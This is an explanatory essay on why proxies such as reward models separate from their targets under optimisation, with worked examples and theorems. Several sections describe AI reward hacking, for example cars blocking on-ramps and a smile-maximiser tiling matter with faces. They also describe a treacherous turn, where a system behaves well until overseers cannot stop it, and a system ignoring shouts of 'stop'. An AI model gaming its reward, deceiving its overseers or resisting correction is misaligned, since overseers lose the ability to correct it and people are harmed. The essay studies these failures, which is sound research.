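# Why a reliable proxy can separate from its target under optimisation

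## What a proxy is and where it has been checked

A proxy is a measurable signal that stands in for a target, the thing people want but find harder to measure. Schools use test scores as a proxy for learning, and doctors use blood pressure as a proxy for heart health. Targets are often slow, expensive or impossible to observe directly, so nearly every organisation relies on proxies, and many work well enough. Problems begin when people try to improve the proxy instead of only measuring it. For example, teachers who drill pupils on last year's exam papers can raise scores without raising learning by the same amount.

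The difficulty is greater in artificial intelligence, because training an AI system largely consists of increasing a number. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the standard example. The company wants its language models to give helpful and accurate answers, but judging each answer takes a careful human reader. It therefore trains a second network, a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and uses those predictions as the training signal. The reward model's score is thus a proxy for the target, helpfulness. Researchers have also discussed smiles as a proxy for happiness and an expert's approval as a proxy for a plan's soundness.

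People usually adopt a proxy because they have compared it with the target over some range of situations and found that the two rise and fall together. That range is the proxy's validated domain. The comparison may be a formal study or just a designer's sense of how things normally go. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects for a high proxy score. Choosing the highest-scoring essay out of a million applies far more pressure than choosing the higher-scoring of two.

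### A correlation belongs to a set of cases

The correlation between a proxy and its target is an average over cases, so it depends on how often each kind of case occurs. If those frequencies change, the correlation can change too, even if the proxy and the target keep the same values in every case.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this dependence into its definition of a proxy. The definition starts from a reference policy, meaning the way a system behaves before anyone optimises it against the proxy. A score counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that policy produces. The definition places almost no limit on how far the two can differ in cases that the reference policy rarely or never reaches. A stricter definition can exclude practically every proxy in use. Laidlaw and colleagues cite earlier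 work that looked for "unhackable" proxies and found that only a rescaled copy of the true reward qualified.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause a catastrophe, formally states the limits of such a correlation. Let M be the proxy, V the target and D₀ the cases already examined. Even if Corr(M, V) > 0 over D₀, the policy with the highest expected M need not have the highest expected V. This is because the correlation describes past outcomes, and the choice of policy determines which outcomes occur next.

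### Two ways of leaving the validated domain

A proxy can separate from its target when conditions change, even if nobody is exploiting it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) mentions an image classifier that learned to recognise insects from photographs taken in nature. Most of the insects sat on leaves, so the classifier came to treat foliage as a sign of an insect. It can fail when an insect appears on an unusual background, because the photograph differs from the ones it learned from.

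The optimiser's own search can also change the cases to which the proxy is applied. Laidlaw and colleagues studied a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate a stream of human drivers. The target was short commutes, and the proxy was average vehicle speed. Under ordinary human driving, faster traffic means shorter commutes. But when the researchers trained the self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still indefinitely. The simulator's true reward was total commute time with a minus sign. On this measure, the reference policy scored −2.28 thousand and the speed-maximising policy −57.38 thousand, about 25 times worse. A policy trained directly on commute time scored −0.93 thousand, so it was possible to improve on the reference policy.

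Human drivers hardly ever park on a ramp for good, so a study of normal traffic would have held next to no evidence about that situation. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and insulin dosing, in a toy gardening task and in the training of a language model: a positive correlation under the reference policy, then a true reward below the starting level after unrestrained optimisation. (For the language model, a larger reward model played the part of the true reward, so that result compares two learned scores and not a score with human judgement.)

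A search can also change the world its later cases come from. Maier and colleagues describe a recommendation system whose suggestions gradually change what its users like, so one year's data no longer describe the next year's users. They leave this effect, called performativity, out of their main argument because they consider the research on it too preliminary.

The two routes call for different checks. A change in the world does not particularly favour cases that the proxy overrates, and fresh samples from the new conditions will usually show how well the proxy still works. A search for high scores tends to favour such cases. If some situation combines a high score with a poor outcome, a strong enough search will tend to find it, even if it was rare at the start. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore recommends validating a proxy under the selection pressures and interventions it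 will guide, and adds that not every proxy becomes harmful.

### Three answers

The economist Joshua Gans (2026) illustrates the mechanism in an appendix to *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, with an example small enough to compute by hand. A language model can give only three answers to a certain prompt. Each answer has a true quality, which Gans defines as the probability that the answer is acceptable to the user, and a spurious score for a feature unrelated to acceptability. The proxy is a flawed reward equal to 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times the spurious score.

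| Answer | Probability | True quality | Spurious score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Middling | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before optimisation, the model's answers have an average quality of 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.743. Gans notes that proxy and quality have a positive covariance under these probabilities. The correlation, calculated from his numbers, is about 0.88, which would satisfy most people approving a metric, but the worst answer has the highest proxy score.

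The 0.88 already includes the bad answer, which barely affects it because it comes up only once in fifty times. If the bad and middling answers swapped frequencies, so that the bad one appeared 49 per cent of the time and the middling one 2 per cent, the correlation would drop to about −0.40, even though no answer had changed in quality or score. At the original frequencies, a small check might miss the problem, because someone who reads twenty randomly drawn answers has a two-in-three chance of not seeing the bad one.

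Gans applies optimisation pressure as reinforcement learning from human feedback does, the usual method of training a language model against a reward model. In his formula, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(score/λ), so a smaller λ means harder optimisation. As λ approaches zero, all the probability collects on the bad answer and average quality falls to 0.4. He proves that quality must drop below 0.743 at some value of λ, and by his numbers this happens near λ = 0.008. Milder optimisation improves quality, which peaks at about 0.86.

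### Best-of-N

A simpler way to apply pressure is best-of-N: draw N answers from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The results in the rest of this example are arithmetic from Gans's numbers and do not appear in his paper. Best-of-N returns the middling answer only if all N draws are middling, which has probability 0.49^N. It returns the bad answer whenever at least one draw is bad, with probability 1 − 0.98^N. In all other cases it returns the good one. The expected quality is therefore

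0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98^N − 0.3 × 0.49^N.

| N | Chance of the bad answer | Expected proxy score | Expected quality | Correlation among the answers returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 | 0.26 |
| 19 | 32% | 0.626 | 0.741 | −1.00 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 | −1.00 |

At first, selection mostly removes middling answers, and quality improves. By N = 4 few of those are left to remove, and more draws mainly raise the chance of drawing the bad answer. From N = 5 onwards the proxy score keeps rising while quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. Near N = 19 the whole gain in quality has gone, and at N = 100 the user would be far better off with a single unselected answer. The last column shows the link between proxy score and quality weakening and then reversing. By N = 19 practically every answer returned is either good or bad, and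 the bad one has the higher score.

Anyone who tested this system at N = 2 and again at N = 4 would have seen two improvements in a row.

The outcome depends heavily on the particular numbers. If the bad answer's proxy score is lowered from 0.64 to 0.61, the good answer has the highest proxy score, and quality rises steadily towards 0.9 however large N becomes. Yet the correlation under the reference policy hardly changes, from 0.88 to about 0.91. Correlation alone therefore can't show which of the two proxies is safe under unlimited selection and which is ruinous. Gans chose his numbers to prove that a proxy with a good correlation can still fail disastrously, and his example doesn't show how often real reward models do so.

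### Measuring the pressure: KL divergence

N is a convenient dial for best-of-N, but other training methods have no N. To compare them, researchers usually ask how far the optimised policy has moved from the reference policy, and measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence for short. For an optimised policy π and a reference policy π_ref it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average, over outputs y drawn from π, of log [π(y) / π_ref(y)].

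If the two policies are identical, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. The divergence becomes large when the optimised policy often produces outputs that the reference policy almost never produces. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. OpenAI gives the example of a system that keeps sampling until an output falls into a chosen class. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of that class's original probability. If that probability was one in a hundred, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

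For best-of-N the usual formula is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N,

which gives 0.64 nats at N = 4 and 3.62 at N = 100. The growth is slow. OpenAI calculates that a divergence of 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples, which is why developers turn to reinforcement learning when they want to optimise harder.

The formula assumes that the same output, or the same score, practically never comes up twice. This is nearly true of long texts, but not of a model with three possible answers. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that in general the formula gives only an upper limit on the true divergence. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. At most, best-of-N always returns the better output, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as N increases.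 In the three-answer example, the true divergence is 0.47 nats at N = 4, 1.11 at N = 19 and 3.10 at N = 100, while the formula gives 0.64, 2.00 and 3.62.

KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ, not whether the difference makes quality better or worse. In the example, quality rises by a tenth of a point over the first 0.47 nats, then loses that gain over roughly the next 0.6.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

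In 1975, Charles Goodhart wrote in a discussion of British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came two decades later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the rewording and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

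Neither sentence gives a reason for the collapse. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four reasons.

In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the target plus random noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. The top scorer in an entrance exam is probably able, but probably also had some luck. If ability and luck both follow normal distributions with the same spread, a mark four points above the average predicts an ability only two points above it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable, since every inexact measure has it, but it is also the mildest variant. As long as the noise is normal, the top scorer is still the best choice and a higher mark still predicts more ability, so the link between mark and ability weakens but does not reverse.

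The extremal variant arises when selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was designed for, so a link between measured wind and storm damage that held on ordinary days fails in a hurricane. The cause can be a real change of regime, as with the gauge, or a model that was too simple from the start. For example, a straight line may fit a curve well over the observed range and miss it badly outside. Gans's three answers are an extremal case because nobody tampered with anything and the search reached a rare case in which score and quality diverge. His example shows that extremal failure can produce full reversal.

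Regressional and extremal failures can arise just from selecting among existing cases. The causal variant requires an intervention, in which someone acts to raise the proxy and the action breaks its connection to the target. A teacher who alters the grades in the register raises the measure without teaching anyone. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a planner who uses a map of wind speeds to choose sites for windmills, then builds so many in one area that they slow the wind. Often the result is only decoupling. The altered grades no longer show what pupils have learned, but the pupils know as much as before. Reversal is possible when the intervention itself does harm, and Manheim and Garrabrant warn that extreme interventions can achieve less than moderate ones. The blocked on-ramps seem to combine the causal and extremal variants, since the cars' own actions created the unfamiliar situation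 they ended up in.

The adversarial variant involves a second party with aims of its own. The traditional example, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legendary, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India. People bred cobras to collect the money, and the country ended up with more snakes than before. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, model this kind of failure with a predictor that learns from clean data and then meets people who alter their own characteristics, at a known cost, to get a better prediction. Standard fitting methods give biased results once this manipulation begins. For certain kinds of cost, Hennessy and Goodhart derive a fitting method that evaluates each candidate rule on the data as people would manipulate them in response to that rule. The method works because the model specifies what manipulation costs.

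Manheim and Garrabrant sort failures by cause, so severity needs a separate scale. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. Causes and severities do not match one to one. Extremal failure, for example, may lose a little of the target's value or all of it, depending on what lies in the region that the search reaches. Judging whether a result is harmful also requires a baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues use "reward hacking", their term for a proxy exploited at the target's expense, only when the optimised policy does worse than the reference policy. By that standard, the three-answer system still does not count as reward hacking at N = 18, although its answers have been getting worse since N = 5.

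## The argument that a proxy fails once more options are available

In the three-answer example, the harmful answer was available from the start, and optimisation only made it more frequent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued since 2003 that the greater danger comes from options a system does not yet have during testing. A proxy can then pass every test because the easiest ways to raise it are still beyond the system's power or understanding.

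### Hibbard's proposal

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001), a visualisation researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, asked how people could live safely alongside machines far more intelligent than themselves. He rejected fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because he thought rules were always ambiguous and worried that a "super-intelligent lawyer" would search them for loopholes. He proposed instead to give machines emotions to guide their learning. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the trained recogniser into more complex machines as their innate values, so that human happiness would reinforce a machine's behaviour and unhappiness would discourage it. The machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness and treat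 those predictions as values.

The target is human happiness, and the proxy is the recogniser's output. Hibbard warned against reducing a machine's values to one number, such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. Retellings often leave out such details. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), for example, describes a machine that measures its success by the number of smiling faces it perceives. Hibbard proposed a richer signal, and a fair objection has to succeed against that signal.

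Two years later, Hibbard (2003) turned the idea into a draft law in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, a message to the SL4 mailing list. He was answering Yudkowsky, who had challenged supporters of AI regulation to name one specific, enforceable rule that would help. Under his draft, any learning machine above a certain speed, perhaps 10¹⁵ operations per second, would have to start with human happiness as its only reinforcement value. Experts in human behaviour would train the algorithm that recognised happiness.

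### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky replied the same day, and Hibbard (2003) quoted the reply in a later message. Yudkowsky named two things that would satisfy the rule without making anyone's life better: "euphoride", an imaginary euphoria drug, and a vast number of tiny mannequins. The mannequins could presumably have happy faces, voices and postures, and so meet every item on Hibbard's list. Yudkowsky wrote that the scheme would "appear to work" until the machine was able to replace people with mannequins and expected to win any fight over it.

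He returned to the example in a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), which he circulated as a draft in 2006. He asked whether a powerful machine with Hibbard's values would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. The chapter calls such an outcome a technical failure, meaning that the code runs exactly as written but does not do what its programmers think it does. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a critical essay, quotes this term and labels the scenario the "Smiley Tiling Berserker".

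Hibbard objected that a superintelligence would never mistake a molecular picture for a person. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) replied that training would not correct the error in time. A young system cannot make molecular faces, so nobody gets the chance to tell it that they are not smiles. Once it can make them, correction comes too late, because the system gives a few programmers' frowns little weight against an enormous number of tiny faces.

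Yudkowsky also denied that greater intelligence would solve the problem, arguing that it would improve a system's plans without improving its goals. The recogniser is part of the machine, so the machine does not inspect it from outside and correct it. A capable system might understand what its designers meant and still act on the criterion they gave it. *The Value Loading Problem* (Yudkowsky, 2015) connects this point to the philosopher David Hume's observation that writers slide from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be. Two systems could agree on every fact about the world and still rank the same two futures in opposite orders, because a ranking contains information that the facts do not supply.

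### The same criterion over wider options

Arbital's *Context disaster*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a smile-producing system whose abilities grow. The system always chooses whatever produces the most events its recogniser classifies as smiles. At first it can only carry out the tasks people give it, so it produces smiles by doing them well. People smile because they are pleased, so the proxy tracks the target.

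Then the system gains control of some simple robots and discovers tickling. The smiles still come from living people, but they are now weak evidence of how those people's lives are going. Later it learns that heroin produces what its criterion counts as happiness, though the drug does terrible harm to the people who take it. It can then produce smiles without the feeling by stretching mouths into shape with steel fingers, and without a person by building a realistic model of a face. Finally, with control over matter at the molecular scale, it can follow the same criterion it started with by turning everything within reach into tiny smiley faces.

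The sequence follows from the resources that each kind of smile requires. A smile that comes from happiness requires a living person who has food, company and something to be pleased about. The criterion gives no separate credit for any of these, so a system with limited matter and energy gets more smiles by cutting every use of resources that the recogniser does not check. Arbital calls this edge instantiation, meaning that the highest value of a function often lies at an extreme corner of the range of possibilities, where people would find the outcome bizarre. This is the strongest reason for calling failure the default, since almost any criterion leaves out something that people care about and that takes resources to provide.

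Arbital also states the argument formally. Let V be the true value of an outcome to people, with zero set at the value of never running the system at all. Let U be the criterion the system maximises. Π₁ is the narrow set of policies, or overall plans of action, that the system can devise and carry out early on, and Π₂ is the wider set it has later. If π₁ is the policy in Π₁ with the highest expected U, and π₂ is the policy in Π₂ with the highest expected U, the failure occurs when

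E[V | π₁] > 0 and E[V | π₂] < 0.

Here E[V | π] is the expected true value of following policy π. The plan the system ranks highest does good when it has few options but does harm once it has more. Its options can widen because it acquires new tools or because it becomes clever enough to think of plans that were already physically possible.

If Π₂ includes everything in Π₁ and the system's beliefs stay the same, the best available U cannot fall, because the system can always keep its old plan. V can still fall, and someone who watched only the proxy score would see it hold steady or improve.

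Repairing the criterion after each failure may not help much. In Arbital's story, the programmers notice the tickling and change the criterion to rule it out. This removes one plan but leaves the others in the same order, so the system chooses the next plan in the ranking, which may be just as bad. Programmers can only rule out plans they have seen or imagined.

A proxy can fail in this way without any deception. Arbital treats deception as a separate failure, the treacherous turn, in which the system realises early on that its programmers would rewrite its criterion if it gave anyone heroin, so it behaves well until they can no longer stop it. In the formal version, the programmers expect π₁ to have a good outcome while the system already expects a bad one. A reader's comment under Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* explains why a smile-maximiser might act this way. Pleasing its programmers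 would produce trivially few smiles compared with the number it could manufacture later, so once it understood this, its main motive for behaving well would be to keep their trust. Failure through wider options could occur in much simpler systems, because it doesn't require the long-range planning and good model of human reactions that a treacherous turn does.

### What labelled examples leave open

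In the essay, Yudkowsky asks how a recogniser trained on ordinary smiles would come to accept molecular ones. He begins with an old story about the US Army, for which he never found an original source and which he allows may be untrue. Researchers took 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of empty forest. They trained a neural network on half of them, and it classified the other half perfectly. On the Pentagon's own photographs it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. The classifier that took foliage as a sign of an insect also relied on the background.

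A counting argument makes the point general. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept of "smile" sorts each of them into smiles and non-smiles, which gives 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each labelled image eliminates half of the remaining concepts, but exactly half of those left class any particular unseen image as a smile. The labels on three smiles and a handful of frowns, cats and boats therefore cannot alone determine how the recogniser will classify a molecular smiley face. That depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some generalisations over others.

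The count proves that examples are useless without a suitable bias, but real learning methods may have one. Their success on new photographs suggests that their biases often match human categories quite well. Yudkowsky's case therefore also depends on the claim that novel cases differ from new photographs because people settle them by consulting their values. His example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was publicly disputed. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case did not affect how anyone would label the pictures.

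A perfect recogniser would not fix the scheme either. If it accepted every human expression that Hibbard would call a smile and nothing else, the system would get no reward for molecular faces, but it could still wire a human face into a permanent smile and mass-produce copies of it. Better recognition would exclude pictures of smiles, but it would not ensure that a real smile reflects happiness.

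### Goodhart's Curse

Yudkowsky gave the name Goodhart's Curse to the general tendency behind these examples. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* defines it this way: a system that powerfully optimises U, as a stand-in for V, will in effect seek out the places where U is higher than V. The reason is visible if one writes the score as a sum:

U = V + (U − V).

The second term is the error. Selecting for a high score also selects for a large positive error, just as selecting on the entrance exam also selects for luck. This happens even if the system isn't searching for errors.

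When the scores are estimates of what each possible action is worth, decision theorists call this effect the optimizer's curse. Arbital's example has ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each but are much harder to judge, so their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. All the estimates are unbiased, but if their errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate belongs to a bad action about 90 per cent of the time. On average, the chosen action appears to gain about $99 but actually loses about $17. The chance of choosing a bad action would be only 38 per cent with one action of each kind, and a near certainty with fifty of each. A wider search makes the result worse because it gives the badly understood options more chances to look good by accident.

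Here the errors are largest among the worst options, so selection picks out those options. In the exam example, by contrast, ability and luck had the same spread for every candidate, and the top scorer was still the best choice.

The curse is weaker when estimates are precise, or when the best options are ahead by more than the likely error. It is also weaker when most of the error is shared by all the options, since adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking. A decision-maker who knows how unreliable each estimate is can discount the suspiciously high ones. Arbital accepts this remedy but points out that it relies on correct figures for the unreliability, and a wide enough search will tend to find options for which those figures are wrong.

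Estimation errors shrink as evidence accumulates. The molecular smiley face is a different kind of error. Its high score is the correct result of applying the criterion, so more evidence about the face would not lower it.

### Training signals and learned goals

So far the system has used U directly to choose its actions, as in best-of-N. Any flaw in the scoring immediately affects the choice.

Hibbard, however, wrote about reinforcement, in which a score changes a machine's future behaviour. A machine trained this way need not end up with the score as its goal. A language model trained against a reward model, for example, can run without the reward model once training is over, and its behaviour then depends on the tendencies that training has left in it. A system rewarded for smiles might acquire the aim of producing smiles, the aim of pleasing people, or a mixture of unrelated drives that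 happened to lead to smiles under training conditions. While the system's options were limited, nobody could tell these possibilities apart by watching what it did.

Human evolution is a familiar parallel. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it produced people who want sex, food and company rather than people whose goal is to reproduce, and many of them use contraception.

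The distinction weakens the prediction of a galaxy full of smiley faces, which requires a system that actually maximises smiles. Whether it makes the system any safer depends on which goal training produces. A machine that wanted to please people might remain helpful with much greater powers, or it might settle on giving them heroin. One with a mixture of other drives might lose interest in people's happiness altogether. Arbital says that a system might pursue smiles because its programmers intended it or because training had reinforced that rule. These cases need separate arguments, because a flaw in the proxy is enough to cause trouble in a system that consults the proxy directly, whereas for a trained system one also has to show what it learned.

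### What follows without each premise

The argument assumes a system that maximises strongly, a criterion that stays fixed, and cheap counterfeits of the target within the system's reach.

A system that doesn't maximise strongly may never reach the harmful plans. In Gans's example, mild selection improved the answers and only hard selection ruined them. Arbital discusses "mild optimization", which limits how hard a system optimises, and conservative strategies, which stay close to plans people have already approved. Both would probably lose some of the benefits of a wider search. Arbital warns that a loophole in the definition of "mild" or "conservative" could let the system optimise at full strength anyway. This worry is serious for a powerful maximiser with a restriction added on top, but less so for a system that never searches very hard, because such a system is also less likely to find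 the loophole.

If the criterion can change, people can correct the system as each new option appears, as the programmers did after the tickling. Failure then requires that correction stop working at some point, perhaps because the system resists or because its abilities jump so far that people cannot correct its first mistake. The argument would be much weaker if those abilities grew gradually and people corrected the system successfully at every stage. Hibbard (2006) gave up hard-wired recognition in favour of recognition that people's reactions would keep updating, though Yudkowsky objected that a machine could mass-produce signs of agreement as easily as smiles.

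In a more ambitious design, the system treats U as a provisional estimate of another quantity, T, which the programmers define and hope is the same as V. In Arbital's example, they define T by what human brains want. The young system knows little about brains, so it treats human behaviour as evidence about T and takes notice when someone warns it that killing the cat is bad. Later it scans a brain in complete detail, works out T exactly, and finds that T is highest when people receive heroin. Shouts of "stop" no longer affect it, because they add no information about T. The definition was wrong from the start, but the system's uncertainty had kept it from acting on the mistake. Programmers could make the system permanently cautious, but according to Arbital, enough caution to make it safe might prevent it from ever acting.

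The example shows that the definition of T can contain an error even when the estimate has none. It does not show that every workable definition contains a serious error. If T closely matched V across all the outcomes the system could bring about, the same growth in knowledge would make the system better.

Even unlimited maximisation of a proxy can be harmless when there is no easy way to counterfeit the target. A chess program that can only make legal moves cannot fake a checkmate, so searching harder makes it win more often. An optimiser will also prefer a counterfeit only if it takes fewer resources than the real thing. If making a model of a smiling face took more resources than satisfying a user, a smile-maximiser would satisfy users first and make models only when it had no one left to satisfy. The harm would then depend on whether making the models used up things that people needed.

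According to Arbital, nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions for Goodhart's Curse. Any such statement would have to allow for normally distributed cases like the exam, an exception that Arbital credits to Scott Garrabrant. Another clue is that the relationship between smiles and happiness is not symmetrical. Maximising true happiness would also produce more smiles than usual, though perhaps only one in 10³⁰ of the number physically possible, whereas maximising smiles would produce almost no happiness. The happiest outcome is therefore a small local peak in the number of smiles, far below the highest peak, where nobody is left to be happy.

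## Theorems on when maximising a proxy ends badly

Goodhart's Curse has no exact general statement yet, but several researchers have proved results about simplified models. Readers can check whether each model's assumptions hold in a real case. The best-known model concerns a proxy that leaves out part of what people want.

### A proxy with something missing

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of numbers, here called features. For a recommendation system, the features might be advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The target increases with every feature. The proxy depends on fewer of them, perhaps only revenue and engagement, because well-being is extremely hard to measure.

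A cost function C represents limited resources. It rises whenever any feature rises, and a state s of the world is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. Each feature also has a floor, the lowest value it can take. A robot moves the world through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing about the path the robot takes.

If the world settles into a final state, every feature that the proxy omits is at its floor. Suppose the community's well-being were still above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly, which would free resources without changing the proxy. Spending those resources on revenue would raise the proxy, so the state would not be the proxy's maximum. The same argument works for any other omitted feature.

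The economists Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers with several tasks shift effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies their model to AI systems trained against a reward model.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's worked example, the target is the sum of four features (revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being), whose squares may add up to at most 100. The target reaches its maximum of 20 when each feature is 5. If no feature can fall below zero, a robot that maximises revenue plus engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and no diversity or well-being, for a total of about 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell started from a state with plenty of diversity and well-being, and the total eventually fell below its starting value whichever two features they put in the proxy.

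But they point out that an omitted feature at its floor may not be a loss. Suppose two features, x and y, satisfy x + y ≤ 5, the target is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. Each unit of resources adds twice as much to the target when spent on y than on x, so giving up x entirely is the right decision, and maximising the proxy also maximises the target. A theorem showing that maximising a proxy does harm therefore needs a further condition.

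### One final state, two starting points

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). The target is x + y, the proxy is x, and the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with neither feature below zero. Each extra unit of a feature doubles its term in the constraint, so a balanced mixture allows a higher total than a large amount of one feature. The target is highest at x = y ≈ 3.32, where it is about 6.64. The proxy is highest when y = 0 and 2^x = 19, where x and the target are both only about 4.25.

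Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), where the target is 6. That state uses 8 + 8 = 16 units of resources, leaving 4 unused. The table follows an optimiser that uses these 4 first, then starts to reduce beauty. The intermediate steps are calculated from Neth's constraint.

| x | y | Target, x + y | Beauty lost per further unit of happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 | none while resources remain |
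| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 | 1.5 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 | 4 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 | 9 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 19 |

The target first rises by more than half a point, then falls far below its starting value. From then on, each equal gain in the proxy comes with a larger loss in the target, but the optimiser continues because the proxy is still rising.

Now suppose the world starts at (2, 2), where the target is 4. There are enough spare resources to raise x to 4 without changing y, which brings the target to 6. From (4, 2) the route is the same as in the table, and the target ends at 4.25. It loses most of its gain but still ends slightly higher than it began.

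Both runs finish in the same state, where the target is 4.25, so a run that starts above that value ends in a loss and one that starts below it ends in a gain. The final target also depends on how far beauty can fall. If the floor were −1 instead of zero, the final target would be about 3.3, and even the start at (2, 2) would end in a loss. With a floor of −10, the proxy would finish less than 0.1 higher than with a floor of zero, while the target would fall to about −5.7.

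### Why compactness is the wrong condition

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require that, for every level u, the set of states that satisfy the cost constraint and have a target value of at least u be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must either exceed the available resources or push the target below u. This tends to hold when each additional unit of a feature adds less to the target, or uses more resources, than the one before.

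They prove that compactness is necessary and sufficient for a strong kind of failure. In this failure, for any proxy that omits a feature and any level u, however low, fully optimising the proxy will take the target down to u or below if the floor of an omitted feature is low enough.

Neth argues that the condition is too weak because the outcome depends so heavily on that floor. His example satisfies compactness, but the world that starts at (2, 2) still ends better off, since beauty cannot fall below zero. The theorem proves that maximising the proxy would be ruinous if things could get bad enough, but it does not establish whether they can.

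Neth also finds the condition too strong, because it excludes every target with a limit on how bad things can get. If the target can never fall below u, every feasible state is at least as good as u. The definition ignores the floors, so the set of feasible states has no lower boundary and cannot be compact. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks all states in the same order. Compactness now fails, but the optimiser still takes the world from (3, 3) to the same corner, which is still worse than the start.

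### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions in its place. Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state that maximises the target has at least one omitted feature above its floor. Maximising the proxy puts all the omitted features at their floors, so when Minimal Balance holds, it cannot also maximise the target. The happiness and beauty example satisfies Minimal Balance from any starting point, because the best state contains 3.32 units of beauty.

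Maximising the proxy can miss the best state and still improve on the starting state, as the run from (2, 2) shows. Actual Balance is therefore defined relative to the starting state. It holds if some omitted feature starts above its floor and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the start. The best feasible state without beauty is worth 4.25, which is less than the value of (3, 3) but more than that of (2, 2), so the condition holds from (3, 3) and fails from (2, 2). Whenever it holds, maximising the proxy to the end leaves the target lower than at the start.

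Neth gives the everyday example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. It may be worth accepting slightly less significant work in order to publish more papers. But if a department went from having some significant work to having none, no number of papers would make up for it.

He also defines two measures of loss, both in terms of the target's value. Ideal proxy loss is the gap between the best feasible state and the state that maximises the proxy, about 2.4 in the example. It is the most that could be gained by finding and maximising the true target instead. Actual proxy loss is the drop from the starting state to the state that maximises the proxy. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a small gain, from (2, 2).

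The new conditions need less information about the target than Compactness does. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, and Minimal Balance requires only agreement about which states are best. Compactness also depends on the numbers attached to the ranking, so it could fail when Neth rescaled the target.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, though. Once an omitted feature is certain to reach its floor, the condition amounts to a claim that this would be worse than the present. One referee made a similar complaint about the original theorems in the reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The referee thought the theorems depended heavily on assuming that more of every feature is better. The result is still useful because it reduces a hard question about optimisation to the more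 manageable question of whether the proxy omits anything whose complete loss nothing else could make up for. Few people would deny that human survival is such a feature.

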